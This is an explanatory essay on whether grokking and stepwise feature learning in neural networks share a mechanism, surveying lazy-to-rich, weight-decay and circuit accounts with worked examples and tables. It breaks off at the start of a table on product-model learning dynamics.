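# Grokking and stepwise feature learning: are they the same phenomenon?

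## Two kinds of sudden improvement and what "the same" could mean

Grokking and stepwise learning are both patterns in which a neural network makes no visible progress for a long stretch of training and then improves quickly. In grokking, the network starts to perform well on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues named the pattern in *Grokking* (2022), after they saw it in small networks learning tables of arithmetic. In stepwise learning, the loss, a number that measures the network's error, alternates between plateaus and rapid drops, and each drop marks a newly learned feature. The best-known example comes from image models that learn without labels, described in Imbue's *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023).

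The two kinds of improvement look similar, so one mechanism might produce both. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what the claim means, and people who argue about it often mean different things.

### The vocabulary of training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph or the sum "a + b", and produces an output. The loss measures how far that output is from the training target. When the task is to pick the right answer from a list, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. This loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability shrinks toward 0. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the fraction of examples on which the network ranks the right answer first.

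Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. At every step the computer works out the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

w(next) = w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the weights, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. As the steps become very small, the sequence of separate steps becomes a smooth motion, dw/dt = −∇L(w), as Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in their review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. Theorists prefer the smooth version because they can sometimes solve it by hand. Below, "equations of motion" means equations of this kind.

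Researchers train a network on only part of their examples, the training data, and keep the rest as test data (many papers say "validation data"). The generalisation gap is the difference between the network's performance on the two at the same point in training. A network that has learned nothing also has a small gap, because it does equally badly on both.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the average colour of a photograph. Which features a network acquires, and when, depends partly on its initialisation scale, the size of the random weights it starts with. Large starting weights tend to put a network in the lazy regime, where it fits the data while its internal features hardly change. In the rich regime, the features change to suit the task. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero during training. In plain gradient descent, it shrinks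 every weight by the same small fraction at each step, in addition to the gradient update.

### One run of each kind

In a typical grokking experiment, a network learns modular addition, the task of predicting a + b modulo p. With p = 12, this is clock arithmetic, where nine plus five is two. Researchers train the network on half the entries in the full addition table, test it on the other half, and plot both accuracies against the number of training steps.

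Training accuracy climbs to almost 100% early on, while test accuracy stays near chance. At this point the network appears to have memorised its half of the table without finding a rule. If the run continues, perhaps for hundreds of times as many steps as the memorising took, test accuracy also climbs to nearly 100%, closing a generalisation gap that was wide for most of the run. The training loss falls early too, but the test loss first rises, because the network is becoming confident in wrong answers, and falls only much later.

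A typical stepwise run starts with very small weights and no labels. The computer makes two altered views of each photograph, by cropping it or shifting its colours. The loss is lower when the network gives both views similar embeddings (the vectors it outputs to represent inputs), but it also penalises giving every photograph the same vector. The embeddings of all the photographs nevertheless start close to a single point. The loss then falls in steps. It is flat at first, drops quickly as the embeddings spread out along one direction, and goes flat again until they spread along another.

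That description of the staircase doesn't include a test curve. If we added one by computing the loss on photographs kept out of training, it might follow the training curve closely or lag behind it, and the run would count as stepwise either way. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) calls this behaviour "incremental learning" and likewise describes it by the long plateaus and sharp drops of a single loss curve.

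Grokking needs both curves. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) defines the grokking delay as

ΔT = T(grok) − T(train)

where T(train) is the first step at which training accuracy reaches 99% and T(grok) the first step at which test accuracy does. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) sets the bar for unseen data at 98% instead, and treats a delay of zero as immediate generalisation, with no grokking at all. Take away either curve and there is nothing to subtract.

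If a network never sees the same training example twice, its training loss is in effect a test loss, so the two curves coincide and grokking is impossible. The loss can still stay flat and then drop sharply. Gopalani and Hu (2025) study this kind of training in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* and call the pattern "abrupt learning".

The formula for ΔT also doesn't require a jump. A test curve that rises slowly, well behind the training curve, has a large delay too. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that grokking was never strictly defined. Researchers tend to call a run more "grokking-like" when the time gap is longer, when the network fits the training data almost perfectly, and when the late rise is more abrupt, at least on the chosen measure. Abruptness in grokking is therefore a matter of degree,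 whereas stepwise learning requires distinct drops in the loss.

### Four claims in one sentence

Saying that grokking and stepwise feature learning are the same phenomenon can mean that their curves look alike. Anyone with the two plots can check this same-shape claim, provided they specify which curves they are comparing, since the striking curve is test accuracy in grokking but usually training loss in a stepwise run. The claim is also weak, because many processes start slowly and speed up in the middle.

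A stronger reading is that the same equations of motion govern the jump. One candidate for such an equation is the logistic,

ds/dt = k·s·(1 − s)

in which a quantity s grows in proportion to its own size until it approaches a ceiling at 1. If s starts near zero, it seems to do nothing for a long time and then shoots up. The claim of same equations would hold if some quantity inside a grokking network and some quantity inside a stepwise one both obeyed this law during their jumps. It would be a real discovery, but bacteria filling a dish and a rumour going round a town also follow the logistic, and nobody takes them for one phenomenon.

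Most people who ask whether grokking and stepwise learning are the same want to know whether the delay in improvement has the same cause, but "delay" refers to a different interval in each case. In grokking it is the time between fitting the training data and succeeding on the test data, while in a stepwise run it is the length of a plateau between two drops in the loss. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) also suggests that some rival accounts of grokking work at different levels of analysis and may describe different aspects of one process. For example, "the weights shrank" and "the features improved" might describe the same event. An account of grokking in terms of weights could therefore be compatible with an account of steps in terms of features, even if the two look different.

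Finally, the sentence can mean that both phenomena respond alike when an experimenter changes the initialisation, the amount of data or the regularisation (weight decay and other measures that favour simpler solutions). This is the claim that experiments can test most directly. It also bears on cause, since a shared cause should produce a shared response, at least when the change acts on that cause. Inferring a shared cause from a shared response is less safe. The settings are also less separate than they look. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) lists four ways of making a network lazy: widening it, enlarging its initial weights, rescaling its outputs and rescaling the labels. Experiments that change different settings may therefore be varying the same underlying property.

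### Two runs with the same curves

An invented example shows how same shape can hold while same cause fails. A network has to sort inputs into two classes. Its output on an unseen input is the sum of two parts: a signal of size s, which always points to the right class, and noise of typical size n, which points either way at random. If the noise follows a bell curve, the test accuracy is

Φ(s/n)

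where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable comes out below x. The accuracy is 50% when the signal is tiny beside the noise and close to 100% when the signal is several times larger. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, derive a formula of just this form for a simple model of grokking that they can analyse mathematically.

In both runs below, the network reaches 100% accuracy on its training data almost at once and stays there. In run A, the noise is a by-product of memorising and keeps a constant size of 1. The signal starts at 1/1024, because the initial weights were tiny, and doubles every 1,000 steps. In run B, the signal has size 1 from the beginning. The noise starts at 1024 because the initial weights were huge and the network has learned to cancel their effect only on the training examples. Weight decay then halves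 the noise every 1,000 steps.

| Step | Run A: signal / noise | Run B: signal / noise | Test accuracy, both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 / 1 | 1 / 1024 | 50.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.031 / 1 | 1 / 32 | 51.2% |
| 8,000 | 0.25 / 1 | 1 / 4 | 59.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 84.1% |
| 11,000 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0.5 | 97.7% |
| 12,000 | 4 / 1 | 1 / 0.25 | over 99.9% |

Runs A and B have the same training and test accuracy at every step, and both count as grokking. But in run A the useful feature was too weak, while in run B it was at full strength throughout and the remains of the starting weights masked it.

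An experimenter could tell runs A and B apart by changing the initial weights or turning off weight decay. If the initial weights are eight times larger, the signal in run A starts three doublings ahead, so the rise comes 3,000 steps earlier. In run B, the same change makes the initial noise eight times larger, so the rise comes 3,000 steps later. Turning off weight decay doesn't affect run A, but it keeps run B at 50% forever.

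The equations of motion are harder to compare, because whether they are the same depends on which quantity they describe. The ratio s/n follows the same law in both runs, doubling every 1,000 steps, but in one run the signal grows and in the other the noise shrinks.

Gning and Dohmatob point out that fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are distinct events, and that the time between them can have different causes even when the curves look similar. If this is true of two runs on the same task, then a similarity between an accuracy curve from arithmetic and a loss curve from photographs is weak evidence of a common cause.

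### Sudden by which measure?

Run A also shows that how sudden an improvement looks depends partly on what is measured. Its test accuracy stays near 50% for thousands of steps and then rises sharply, but its signal doubles at a constant pace from the first step. On a logarithmic scale, the signal's growth is a straight line, with no change near step 10,000.

Accuracy is especially prone to sudden jumps because it depends only on whether the right answer gets the highest probability. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the probability that a network gives to the right one rises gradually from 0.4 to 0.6. The cross-entropy on that example falls gradually from 0.92 to 0.51, but the accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 when the probability passes 0.5. If many test examples pass 0.5 at about the same time, the accuracy curve jumps even though each probability changed gradually.

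Accuracy also hides improvement after an example is classified correctly. When the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.6 to 0.99, the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.01, but the accuracy does not change. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) stresses that 100% training accuracy implies neither zero loss nor a zero gradient. In a grokking run, the training data can therefore still change the weights after training accuracy reaches 100%.

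When the right answer is a number rather than a choice from a list, the experimenter measures accuracy by picking a tolerance and counting an output as correct if it lies within that distance of the true value. Kumar and colleagues object that the same run can seem to grok at one tolerance and not at another. They distinguish "grokking in accuracy" from "grokking in loss", where the training loss falls early and the test loss only later, and argue for studying the loss because that is what training actually reduces. In their view, grokking in loss implies grokking in accuracy, but not the reverse.

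Even when the loss is flat, the network may be changing internally. Detecting this requires a measure of the feature itself. Gopalani and Hu construct one for transformers, networks in which a mechanism called attention decides how much each position in a sequence contributes to the output. Their measure is the share of attention on the positions the answer depends on, and they can compute it at any training step, whether the loss is flat or dropping.

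The choice of axes also affects how sudden an improvement looks. Plots of grokking often show training time on a logarithmic scale, so that the early memorising and the late rise both fit on the page. In the invented example, the climb from 60% to 98% takes 3,000 of the first 11,000 steps, more than a quarter of an ordinary time axis. On a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, it takes up about 3% and looks almost vertical. A fair comparison of grokking with stepwise learning therefore has to plot the same quantities on the same axes for both: the loss on training data, the loss on test data and, if one is known, a measure of the feature.

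## Grokking: late generalisation and its proposed causes

### The first experiments

Power and colleagues trained networks on a random share of each table of operations such as addition or division modulo 97. Every number was an arbitrary symbol that didn't show, for example, that 12 comes after 11 or that 96 is even, so the networks could learn about the numbers only from how they combine.

The operations also included polynomials such as x² + xy + y² and the composition of permutations of five objects (the group S5). The network was always a small transformer with two layers and about 400,000 non-embedding weights.

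The best-known run trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Test loss rose from about step 100 until about step 100,000, then began to fall.

The researchers ran this experiment without weight decay, and allowed ten times the usual number of steps, to show how late generalisation can begin. They trained the network with Adam, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes) that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Most of their other experiments used AdamW, which adds weight decay to Adam. The picture that made grokking famous therefore comes from a run in which nothing explicitly pulled the weights towards zero. This is a problem for several of the explanations below.

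Weight decay still made a large difference. On S5, Power and colleagues compared nine ways of training within a limit of 100,000 steps. With weight decay, the network needed less than half as many training examples as with most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights back towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, though less. They concluded that small weights suit these tasks, but that this explains only part of weight decay's benefit.

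The amount of training data affected the time to generalise far more than the time to fit the training data. On S5, when the training data made up 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the table raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. The time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and if anything fell as the data shrank. With plenty of data, the training and test curves moved together. Long delays between fitting and generalising were typical only when the training set was close to the smallest that let the network generalise within the step limit. On a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised within that limit, even with 95% of the table.

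### The conditions for a delay

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* later varied the conditions more systematically, using networks trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, or 1,882 pairs. One experiment changed only the weight decay, λ, of a four-layer perceptron, a plain network in which each layer feeds the next. Each value of λ was tested in three runs, using gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each weight change over into the next step.

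| Weight decay λ | Runs that grokked | Mean delay (steps) | λ × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | none within 400,000 | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | never fitted the training data | – |

The product of each delay and its λ is nearly constant, so the delay is close to inversely proportional to weight decay over this range. The delay at λ = 0.00005 comes from one run that only just finished within the limit, so the true average is probably higher. At twice the best value of λ, the network couldn't even memorise its training data.

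Transformers trained with AdamW needed much stronger weight decay and followed the pattern less well. The mean delay fell from about 203,000 steps at λ = 0.1 to 35,000 at λ = 0.5, but showed no clear trend at λ = 1, 2 and 5, where it was 44,000, 65,000 and 24,000. The best value reported was 5, but in five runs at that setting the mean delay was 50,800 steps, the same as in five runs at λ = 1. The delay varies so much between random starts that a comparison of three runs proves little.

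The study's apparent effect of depth calls for similar caution. Four-layer perceptrons never grokked, whereas most two-layer ones did, as did three of the five with eight layers and extra stabilising parts. But four-layer perceptrons grokked in all five runs when they were twice as wide and had a quarter of the weight decay and a higher learning rate. The four-layer networks that failed had probably never memorised the training data, because weight decay was too strong for them.

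Grokking thus requires conditions in which a network can memorise its training data and eventually generalise. In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) divide a typical run into a memorisation phase, a plateau and a generalisation phase, and ask what drives the improvement when the training loss is already near zero.

One possible explanation is luck. If the training loss no longer guides the weights, random noise in the gradients might move them among the many solutions that fit the training data until they reach one that generalises. Bertolotti and Cazzola report evidence against this from Barak and colleagues, who studied a task in which the answer depends on a few hidden bits among many. Barak and colleagues found no lucky starting weights and no lucky order of examples. Training several copies of the network at once didn't shorten the wait, as it would if success depended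 on luck. They also found a hidden measure of progress that improved steadily while the network seemed stuck. Most other explanations therefore look for a slow, systematic change in the network's features or in the size of its weights.

### From old features to new ones

Kumar and colleagues argue that generalisation comes late because the network's features change slowly. In their account, the network first fits the training data with its initial features and only later learns features that suit the task.

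The argument begins with an approximation. If the weights w stay close enough to their starting values w₀, the output for an input x is nearly

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

where the gradient ∇f(w₀, x) lists how much the output changes when each weight changes a little. These lists depend only on the starting weights, so they act as a fixed set of features, and training only decides how much of each to use. The network is then doing a kind of linear regression, even if f is a complicated function of x. This is the lazy regime.

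The neural tangent kernel (NTK) compares two inputs by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′)

The kernel K(x, x′) is large if the same weight changes would raise the output for both inputs. When gradient descent raises the output for a training example x, it also raises the output for an unseen input x′ in proportion to K(x, x′). With a squared-error loss, training ends at the solution of kernel regression, a statistical method that predicts a new input's value from its similarity to the training inputs.

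A network with enough weights can usually fit its training data in this way. Whether it also generalises depends on whether inputs that are similar under the kernel have similar answers. If they don't, test performance stays poor or gets worse while the training loss falls. But the approximation is only good for small weight changes. As training continues, the gradients change, and the network can reach solutions that it couldn't have reached by reweighting its original features. If these solutions generalise, the test loss falls late, and the run counts as grokking.

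Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on a problem simple enough to analyse. An input x consists of D random numbers, and the target is

y(x) = ½(β · x)²

where β is a fixed direction that the network has to discover. The network has one hidden layer of N units:

f(x) = (α/N) Σ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

The number α sets the scale of the output, and ε sets how strongly the units respond to squares. Training uses plain gradient descent without weight decay.

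A kernel needs about D² examples because of the number of coefficients it must fit. Multiplying out the square turns the target into a sum of products such as x₁x₂ and x₃², each with its own coefficient. There are D(D + 1)/2 of these products, or 5,050 for D = 100. The random starting weights have no preferred direction, so the initial kernel treats all the products alike and needs a number of examples comparable to the number of coefficients to determine them. A network that can change its features only needs to find β, which is 100 numbers, and a number of examples proportional to D is enough for that.

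The kernel's eigenvalues lead to the same conclusion. Each eigenvalue measures how readily kernel regression learns a certain kind of function, and the number of examples needed is roughly one divided by the eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is 1/D for linear functions of x and, according to the appendix's derivation, 2ε²/D² for quadratic ones (the main text has ε in place of ε²). With between about D and D² examples, the network can therefore generalise only if its features change.

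The test error in this model splits into parts that can be followed during training. Let w̄ be the average of the hidden units' weight vectors, and let M be the average of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ, which records the directions in which the weights point. The error is

¼(|β|²/D − αε·Tr M/D)² + (1/2D²)‖αεM − ββᵀ‖² + (α²/D)|w̄|²

where Tr M is the sum of the diagonal entries of M. The first term is the error from weights of the wrong overall size. The second is large when the weights point in directions other than β. The third measures how much the output depends on x in a linear way, which the target doesn't do at all.

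In a run that grokked, the third term rose first. Linear functions are by far the easiest for the initial kernel to learn, so the network used them to fit its training examples, and its predictions on new inputs got worse. After about 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the training data, the weights began to line up with β, the linear part shrank, and the test loss fell. This is good evidence for the account because it shows that relying on the initial features made predictions worse before the network learned new ones.

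The main experiment varied α. When α is large, a tiny change in the weights moves the output far enough to fit the training data, so the features hardly need to change. Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by α² to keep early fitting equally fast in all runs. Increasing α then lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it because the network learned useful features from the start. In the limit of infinite α, the network never leaves the lazy regime and its final test performance is poor. Lowering ε, which makes the initial kernel worse at the task, also lengthened the delay. However, the network ended with a lower test loss, apparently because good enough starting features reduce the pressure to learn better ones.

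Changing only the labels also produced grokking. The initial features fit labels from later eigenvectors of the starting kernel less well. On one set of random inputs, a network generalised at once with labels from the first eigenvector, grokked with the 70th, and never generalised with the 100th. With more training data, it could generalise on harder labels too.

α had the same effect on more familiar tasks. Other researchers had induced grokking on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by enlarging the starting weights. Kumar and colleagues kept those enlarged weights and shortened the delay, then eliminated it, by reducing α alone. In a one-layer transformer learning modular addition with AdamW, the delay had disappeared at α = 0.15.

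The theory matches experiment less closely for the transformer, though. Kumar and colleagues found that the network diverged from its linear approximation early in training but still grokked, so it can't have stayed at the kernel solution throughout the plateau. They call the transition from lazy to rich training a sufficient but not necessary mechanism for delayed generalisation, which seems right given their evidence.

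### Large weights and slow decay

The other main group of explanations concerns the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attributed grokking to a mismatch in how training and test loss vary with this norm. Training loss is L-shaped, high at small norms and low everywhere else, while test loss is U-shaped, low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights quickly fits the training data, but its norm is above the range where test loss is low. Weight decay then slowly brings the norm down into that range, and the network generalises. Using this idea, they induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks.

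The U by itself doesn't explain why smaller solutions should generalise. In 2023, Varma and colleagues proposed an explanation based on "circuits", parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. As Kumar and colleagues summarise the argument, memorising circuits form sooner, but generalising circuits are more efficient, meaning that they can reach the same loss with a smaller weight norm. Once both fit the training data, the loss no longer favours either, but weight decay still penalises large weights, so the network comes to rely more on the generalising circuits.

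This could also explain why the amount of data matters. A lookup table needs an entry for every training example, while a rule for addition stays the same size, so memorising becomes relatively less efficient as the number of examples grows. In modular addition, the general rule that networks find uses a small set of waves of different frequencies.

Both accounts assume that the network can move from one solution to another without losing its fit to the training data. This is possible because a network with many more weights than examples has a connected set of solutions with zero training loss. On that set the gradient of the training loss is zero, so only weight decay changes the weights, moving them slowly towards the nearby solution with the smallest weights.

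Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, works out how long this drift takes. Take a direction in weight space that doesn't affect any training prediction. If q is the position of the weights along it, the training loss has no influence on q, and with plain gradient descent each step only multiplies q by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. After k steps about e^(−ηλk) of the original value is left. With momentum of strength β (a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the direction β above), past steps add up, and the decay is faster by a factor of about 1/(1 − β). The number of steps until q has fallen from q₀ to some small value δ is therefore roughly

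k ≈ ((1 − β)/(ηλ)) · log(q₀/δ)

Some of these directions change the network's predictions on unseen inputs but not on the training examples. Kim calls them the grokking subspace. The other directions change no predictions at all, so they don't matter for grokking. Run B in the previous section worked this way, with leftover noise that showed up only on test inputs.

The theory is exact for models that are linear in their weights, and Kim tested it on one with 60 weights and eight training examples. In this model, the grokking subspace has 12 dimensions, and another 40 dimensions affect nothing. Over 36 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and momentum, the predicted number of steps was accurate to within 2.2%. Kim also enlarged the component in the grokking subspace midway through a run. This left every training prediction unchanged but delayed the decay by 480 steps for each factor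 of e by which the component was enlarged, as the theory predicted. Because the model satisfies the equations by construction, these results confirm the algebra but show little about real networks.

Kim's test on a real network used addition modulo 17, with 158 of the 289 pairs as training data and starting weights five times the usual size. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 400 steps, and test accuracy passed 90% after about 10,500. Across a grid of 27 settings, among the runs that reached 90% within the time limit, the number of steps needed was nearly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). The fitted exponent was 1.01, and exact proportionality would give 1. These results all come from a single random start. Late in training, the test loss approached its final level about 25% more slowly than the formula predicts, which is fairly close for a theory of linear models.

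But Kim also fixed the grokking subspace as it was at step 2,000 and measured how fast the weights shrank along it. They shrank several times more slowly than the test loss improved. Kim concludes that the subspace itself had rotated considerably, as one would expect if the network was learning new features. So the features are changing even in a run where weight decay seems to set the pace.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a similar formula for the total norm:

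T(grok) − T(mem) = Θ( (1/γ) · log(‖w(mem)‖²/‖w(post)‖²) )

T(mem) is the step at which the network has memorised its training data, and w(mem) and w(post) are the weights at that step and after grokking. γ is the rate at which training shrinks the norm, which is ηλ for ordinary gradient descent and at least ηλ for AdamW. Θ means that the delay equals the expression up to constant factors. If ηλ = 0.001 and the squared norm has to fall by a factor of 20, the expression comes to about 3,000 steps.

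In 293 training runs, most of them on modular arithmetic, the delay varied inversely with weight decay (R² = 0.97) and with the learning rate (R² = 0.92), and it increased with the logarithm of the norm ratio (correlation 0.91). Truong and colleagues also used the law to forecast the delay from measurements at the moment of memorisation. The average error was 35% over 60 random starts, which is accurate enough to be useful because the delay can vary by a factor of ten between runs. They report that ordinary gradient descent failed to grok at settings where AdamW succeeded. This failure must depend on the settings, because the perceptrons in the table above grokked without AdamW at a far lower λ.

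Three separate sets of experiments therefore support the inverse relation between weight decay and delay, but they don't settle which account is right. Kumar and colleagues point to an earlier proof that weight decay makes the NTK change at a rate proportional to λ. If grokking is the escape from the lazy regime, and weight decay speeds up that escape, the delay should also be inversely proportional to λ.

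The *Systematic Empirical Study* varied the activation function, the nonlinear operation inside each unit. With the same learning rate and weight decay, perceptrons with the smooth function GELU grokked after 45,600 steps on average, and those with the simpler ReLU after 196,800. In a separate pair of runs at these settings, both networks started at the same average weight size, 0.209, and had nearly the same size when they grokked, 0.024 and 0.022. The norm and the rate of weight decay alone do not easily explain the fourfold difference in grokking time, unless the two networks had very different norms when they finished memorising. A difference in how quickly they learn features would explain it more easily.

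The researchers suggest, based on those measurements, that generalisation becomes possible once the weights shrink to a threshold. In five networks of equal width, the average weight size at the moment of grokking was between 0.016 and 0.025. But each value comes from one run, and in every run the weights had nearly stopped shrinking by then, so a network that grokked somewhat earlier or later for an unrelated reason would have had a similar average.

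### Runs in which the weights grow

Kumar and colleagues found that grokking can happen while the weight norm rises, which counts against the idea that it needs a falling norm. They trained a two-layer perceptron with 100 hidden units on addition modulo 23, using 90% of the pairs, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network fitted its training data after about 2,000 steps and generalised between steps 3,000 and 4,000, while the norm went up. The norm also rose in their polynomial task. Bertolotti and Cazzola mention a stronger test by Golechha, who reversed the sign of the regularisation so that it pushed the weights away from zero, and still saw grokking.

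These runs rule out weight decay as a general cause. With λ = 0, Kim's formula gives an infinite delay, and Kim lists grokking without weight decay among the things the theory doesn't explain. Truong and colleagues prove that a delay requires the memorising solution to have a larger norm than the generalising one. Their theorem assumes regularised training, so the runs without weight decay don't contradict it, but those runs do show that the condition isn't necessary for grokking in general. Truong and colleagues also checked a parity task where the norm grew, and none of the 15 runs had a delay. This result fits the theorem but can't show what happens without regularisation.

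Generalising took less than twice as long as fitting in the perceptron on addition modulo 23, but about a thousand times as long in the division run of Power and colleagues, which also used no weight decay. The lazy-to-rich account allows for long delays, since α can lengthen them, but Kumar and colleagues say they don't understand well how adaptive optimisers such as Adam produce grokking.

The slingshot mechanism is another possible cause of grokking in runs of this kind. Thilak and colleagues, whose work Bertolotti and Cazzola describe, gave this name to a pattern in which the norm of a network's last layer alternates between plateaus and bursts of growth after training accuracy is perfect. Each burst comes with a spike in the loss, and often with a sudden gain in test accuracy. The pattern disappears with weight decay, so it might have contributed to the division run. It can't be the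 general cause either, because Kumar and colleagues got grokking from plain gradient descent.

A falling norm might also be a result of generalisation instead of its cause. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) interpret the circuit account to mean that the network first finds a circuit that generalises, and weight decay can then shrink the weights without harming accuracy. A plot of norm against time looks similar in both cases.

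Lyle and colleagues suggest a link between the weight norm and the features that would make each view partly right. In many modern networks, scaling all the weights in a layer by the same factor leaves the output almost unchanged, so only their direction matters. A step of a given length turns a long weight vector less than a short one. The effective learning rate is therefore η/‖w‖² for gradient descent and η/‖w‖ for optimisers like Adam. Under gradient descent, halving the norm quadruples the effective learning rate, and the features change correspondingly faster.

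To separate the effect of weight norm from that of feature-learning speed, Lyle and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 117 with a method that rescales the weights to their original norm after the updates, so the norm can't fall. They could still trigger grokking at any chosen point by raising the learning rate, and the learning rates that triggered it were those at which the features changed faster. If this holds more widely, weight decay brings on grokking partly because smaller weights let the network learn features faster, and anything else that speeds up feature learning in the same way could bring it on without a fall in the norm.

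In a related experiment, Kumar and colleagues varied both α and weight decay λ in the one-layer transformer. With α = 0.5 and λ = 1, the delay was long. Raising λ to 5 removed it, and raising α to 1.4 as well brought it back. They take this as a sign that weight decay works by pulling the network out of the lazy regime. However, the drift account would also predict that the delay returns if they divided the learning rate η by α² here, as they recommend doing in general. In that case, η fell by a factor of nearly eight while λ rose by a factor of five, leaving ηλ smaller than at the start.

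Drift under weight decay remains a good explanation of timing in runs with weight decay and large starting weights, and it is the only account with a formula precise enough to forecast the delay. Circuit efficiency explains why the network should end up with a general solution in those runs. Neither explains the cases where the norm rises, or where changing α removes the delay while the starting weights stay the same. The lazy-to-rich account explains those cases and can accommodate many of the weight-decay results, but it is less quantitative. Kumar and colleagues give no formula for how long the transition takes or exactly how much data it needs. The two kinds of explanation overlap more than the disagreements between their proponents suggest, because large starting weights are one of the things that make a network lazy.

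### How sudden is the rise?

These accounts all describe gradual change, with features rotating and weights shrinking by a small fraction at each step. Some of the abruptness in these runs comes from the choice of measure and axis, as described earlier.

The perceptron that learned addition modulo 23 is a clear case. Its training accuracy reached 100% when the training loss was still about 0.06, so a loss of that size was low enough to produce correct answers. The test loss fell below 0.06 between steps 3,000 and 4,000, just as the test accuracy rose sharply. The test loss had been changing since the start of training, but the test accuracy didn't reflect this because it was already at zero and couldn't fall further.

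The logarithmic time axis makes the rise in test accuracy look more sudden. In Power and colleagues' plot of the division run, the whole rise, from step 100,000 to about a million, fits into the last sixth of the axis. On a linear axis it would fill nine tenths of the plot and might look slow.

Whether a run counts as grokking also depends on the accuracy threshold. Kim's network passed 50% test accuracy after about 7,000 steps and 90% after about 10,500, so the climb from 50% to 90% took up a third of the run to that point. Its final accuracy was between 96% and 99%, so it may not have grokked by the 99% criterion of the *Systematic Empirical Study*. In that study's baseline run, test accuracy stayed at about 20% before the jump. The researchers describe this as near chance, but with 97 possible answers, chance is about 1%, so the network had already learned something that applied to unseen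 sums.

Occasionally the delay comes entirely from the choice of measure. In the run behind Kumar and colleagues' objection to tolerances, for example, one network learned to imitate another's numerical outputs, a task taken from Liu and colleagues, and its training and test loss fell together throughout. But in the division run and the polynomial task, the test loss rose while the training loss fell, and the test loss came down only later, so the delay there doesn't depend on how anyone defines a correct answer.

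## Stepwise learning: why small initial weights make the loss fall in steps

The loss falls in steps even in a model with no activation functions, no weight decay and no distinction between training and test data, as long as the model stores each thing it learns as a product of two weights that both start small.

### A coefficient made of two weights

Suppose a model has to learn a number S from examples in which the target is S times the input x. A one-layer model predicts θx and adjusts θ. The product model, which Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use as their basic example, predicts abx and adjusts both a and b. The two models can represent exactly the same functions, and they differ only in how they get there. If the inputs have mean zero and variance v, the product model's squared-error loss is

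½v(S − ab)²

and gradient descent with very small steps gives

da/dt = b·v·(S − ab)  and  db/dt = a·v·(S − ab)

Each weight scales the other's gradient. If b is 0.01, a moves at a hundredth of the speed it would have if b were 1. Two small weights therefore grow slowly at first, then speed up, and slow down again as the error S − ab shrinks. In the one-layer model, dθ/dt = v(S − θ), so the speed depends only on the remaining error and is highest at the start.

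If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab obeys

du/dt = 2v·u·(S − u)

This is the logistic equation from the opening section, with s = u/S and k = 2Sv. Its solution is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

u(t)/S = 1 / (1 + (S/u₀ − 1)·e^(−2Svt))

where u₀ is the starting product. The one-layer model, starting from zero, follows a plain exponential instead:

θ(t)/S = 1 − e^(−vt)

While u is far below S, it doubles about every 0.35/(Sv) units of time. It grows fastest at u = S/2, and after that the remaining error shrinks exponentially.

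Now take three independent inputs with variances 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Each has its own pair of weights, a target coefficient of 1 and a starting product of 0.0001. Each pair is a mode, an independent part of the problem that the model learns at its own speed. Setting u = S/2 in the sigmoid gives the half-learning time,

t½ = ln(S/u₀ − 1) / (2Sv)

which comes to about 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4 for the three modes. Time here means the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so at a learning rate of 0.001 the model has half-learned the first mode after about 4,600 steps.

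| Time | Product, variance 1 | Product, variance 0.5 | Product, variance 0.25 | Loss, product model | Loss, one-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
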